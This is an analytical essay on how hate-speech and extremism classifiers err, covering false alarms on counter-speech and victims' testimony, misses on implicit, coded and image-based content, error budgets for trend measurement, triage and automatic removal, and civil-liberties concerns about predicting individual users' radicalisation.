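News reports and texts that oppose extremism look like extremist texts because they contain the same words. For the audit, Tonneau and colleagues searched the full day of tweets for nine phrases that call for killing a protected group. Only five of the 90 matches were genuine calls for violence. Classifiers make the same kind of mistake. *HateDay* reports a high-scoring tweet that asked whether a certain political scientist was the one who had called Ukrainians subhuman.

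Many of these errors affect people who write about their own group. Yoder and colleagues tested their classifier on 762 harmless sentences that mention marginalised groups, including some that quote hate speech to reject it. Adding anti-racist writing to the training data raised the share it labelled correctly from 60.5% to 69.2%, while its average AUC on the other tests fell from 0.84 to 0.83. The improved classifier still mislabelled about three in ten of the harmless sentences.

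Victims' testimony is vulnerable for the same reason, since someone who describes an attack often has to repeat what the attacker said. The audit cites a 2024 study in which both human moderators and software silenced people who shared their experiences of racism.

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 5% of 100,000 posts are ordinary religious posts, and a classifier for violence as a religious duty wrongly flags 10% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is under 1%, but about half of the false alarms (500 of 975) are on religious posts. A field test should therefore report false-positive rates separately for the groups most likely to be affected. Synthetic profiles like those of Riabi and colleagues can suggest which groups to check, but the rates themselves have to be measured on real posts.

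Political anger also causes problems for classifiers. In ParsHate, 76% of the hateful tweets attack political targets. One tweet mourned Mahsa Amini, whose death set off protests in Iran in 2022, and cursed those responsible. The annotators labelled it as hate towards the state, but the classifier labelled it as hate towards women, apparently because it mentions "this girl". A government that used such a classifier to remove posts would mostly remove attacks on politicians and political groups, including attacks on itself.

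### What classifiers miss

Hate that depends on shared knowledge is much harder to find than open insults. One Persian tweet asked clerics what colour of rope they would like, a threat to hang them, and the classifier labelled it harmless. Bokaei and colleagues report that their two best fine-tuned models had an F1 of about 0.84 on explicit hate and 0.04 to 0.06 on implicit hate. These scores are rough because the test set probably contained only about 43 implicit tweets, of which the Llama 3 model seems to have found one or two. Implicit tweets were 7% of the hateful tweets but 31% of those the Llama 3 model missed. GPT-5 missed fewer but also flagged innocent metaphors.

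Coded vocabulary causes similar misses. When de Kock and colleagues tested language models on in-group words, the best F1 was 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. Llama 3.3 translated one Incels post about suicide and mass murder as a post about romance and emotional distress. An analyst who read only the translation would have no reason to look further. Some writers also change their wording to avoid detection.

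A text classifier misses narratives in images and videos, and testing it only on text posts will not show how many it misses. In the Facebook groups that Nefriana and colleagues studied, more than half of the posts had no text. If those posts contained a frame as often as the posts with text, a classifier with a recall of 0.8 on text posts would find less than 40% of all posts with the frame. Talat and colleagues therefore call for models that combine text with images, sound and the links between users.

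Missed posts harm the people they attack, who may not be the people researchers had in mind. *HateDay* found that the groups that appear most often in academic datasets are not always the ones attacked most in real tweets.

### How much error each use can bear

| Use | Errors that matter most | What the field test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring trends | Error rates that differ between periods or groups | Similar recall and false-positive rates in each |
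| Sorting posts for people to review | Missed posts and wasted reading time | The share of the frame's posts that reviewers will reach |
| Automatic removal | False alarms | Very high precision for every group of users |

A poor classifier can still measure trends if its errors are stable, because the correction formula removes those errors. However, it is not safe to assume that they are stable. The odd frame counts in the Facebook study went unexplained because no one had checked the classifier on a random sample of the posts it labelled.

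Sorting can tolerate many false alarms because a person makes the decision. But nobody looks at the posts below the cutoff, so reviewers should also read a small random sample of them.

Automatic removal requires an accuracy that is hard even to measure. If 0.3% of posts contain a frame, a classifier that detects half of them needs a false-positive rate of about 0.008% to reach a precision of 0.95, or about one false alarm per 12,600 posts without the frame. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier meets this standard, a tester would need to run it on about 38,000 such posts without any false alarms.

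### Automation at scale and civil liberties

Supporters of automated removal can point to the volume of posts. People posted roughly 98 million original tweets in the audit's eight languages in one day, and reading them all once would take about 120,000 people at 800 tweets each. Reading extremist material also harms the readers, and they judge it inconsistently. The audit's trained annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50, while a program at least applies the same rule to everyone.

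Tonneau and colleagues reply that removing posts without human review would leave more hate online and delete more legitimate speech. Their results support this for the classifiers they tested, although better ones may follow. The volume of posts justifies using a program to choose which ones people review, since that takes far fewer than 120,000 reviewers, but it does not show that the program should decide which to remove. The inconsistency of human reviewers is a better argument for automation, although having several people review each post reduces that inconsistency and costs more.

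Critics worry about censorship and surveillance, and Talat and colleagues acknowledge that research on radicalisation is close to both. These concerns are most serious when a classifier judges people instead of posts. In *Unifying the Extremes*, Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) scored Reddit users on 11 traits derived from psychological questionnaires and predicted who would join incel forums. The AUC of these predictions was just above 0.6 ten months before a user joined and about 0.9 three to four months before.

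A classifier with an AUC of 0.9 might flag 80% of the users who will join an extremist forum and 20% of everyone else. If 100 of 100,000 users were going to join, it would flag 80 of them and 19,980 others. Joining a forum is not a crime, and most members never attack anyone. According to GNET's *Understanding Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremist Activity Online* (2026), most studies of extremists' online behaviour have no comparison group, so they cannot show what distinguishes violent extremists from the rest. The project it describes is nevertheless meant to inform the risk assessments of police, intelligence agencies and technology companies.

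Defenders of these tools answer that the danger depends on how they are used. A researcher who publishes only monthly totals doesn't need to keep usernames, and a platform can let people make the decisions and hear appeals. That answer is convincing for measuring trends but weaker for sorting posts, because anyone with the ranked list can also see who wrote them. It hardly applies to predictions about individuals.

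Tonneau and colleagues also suggest showing hateful posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. This does less damage when the classifier is wrong, but people can't appeal if they don't know that a platform has limited who sees their post.
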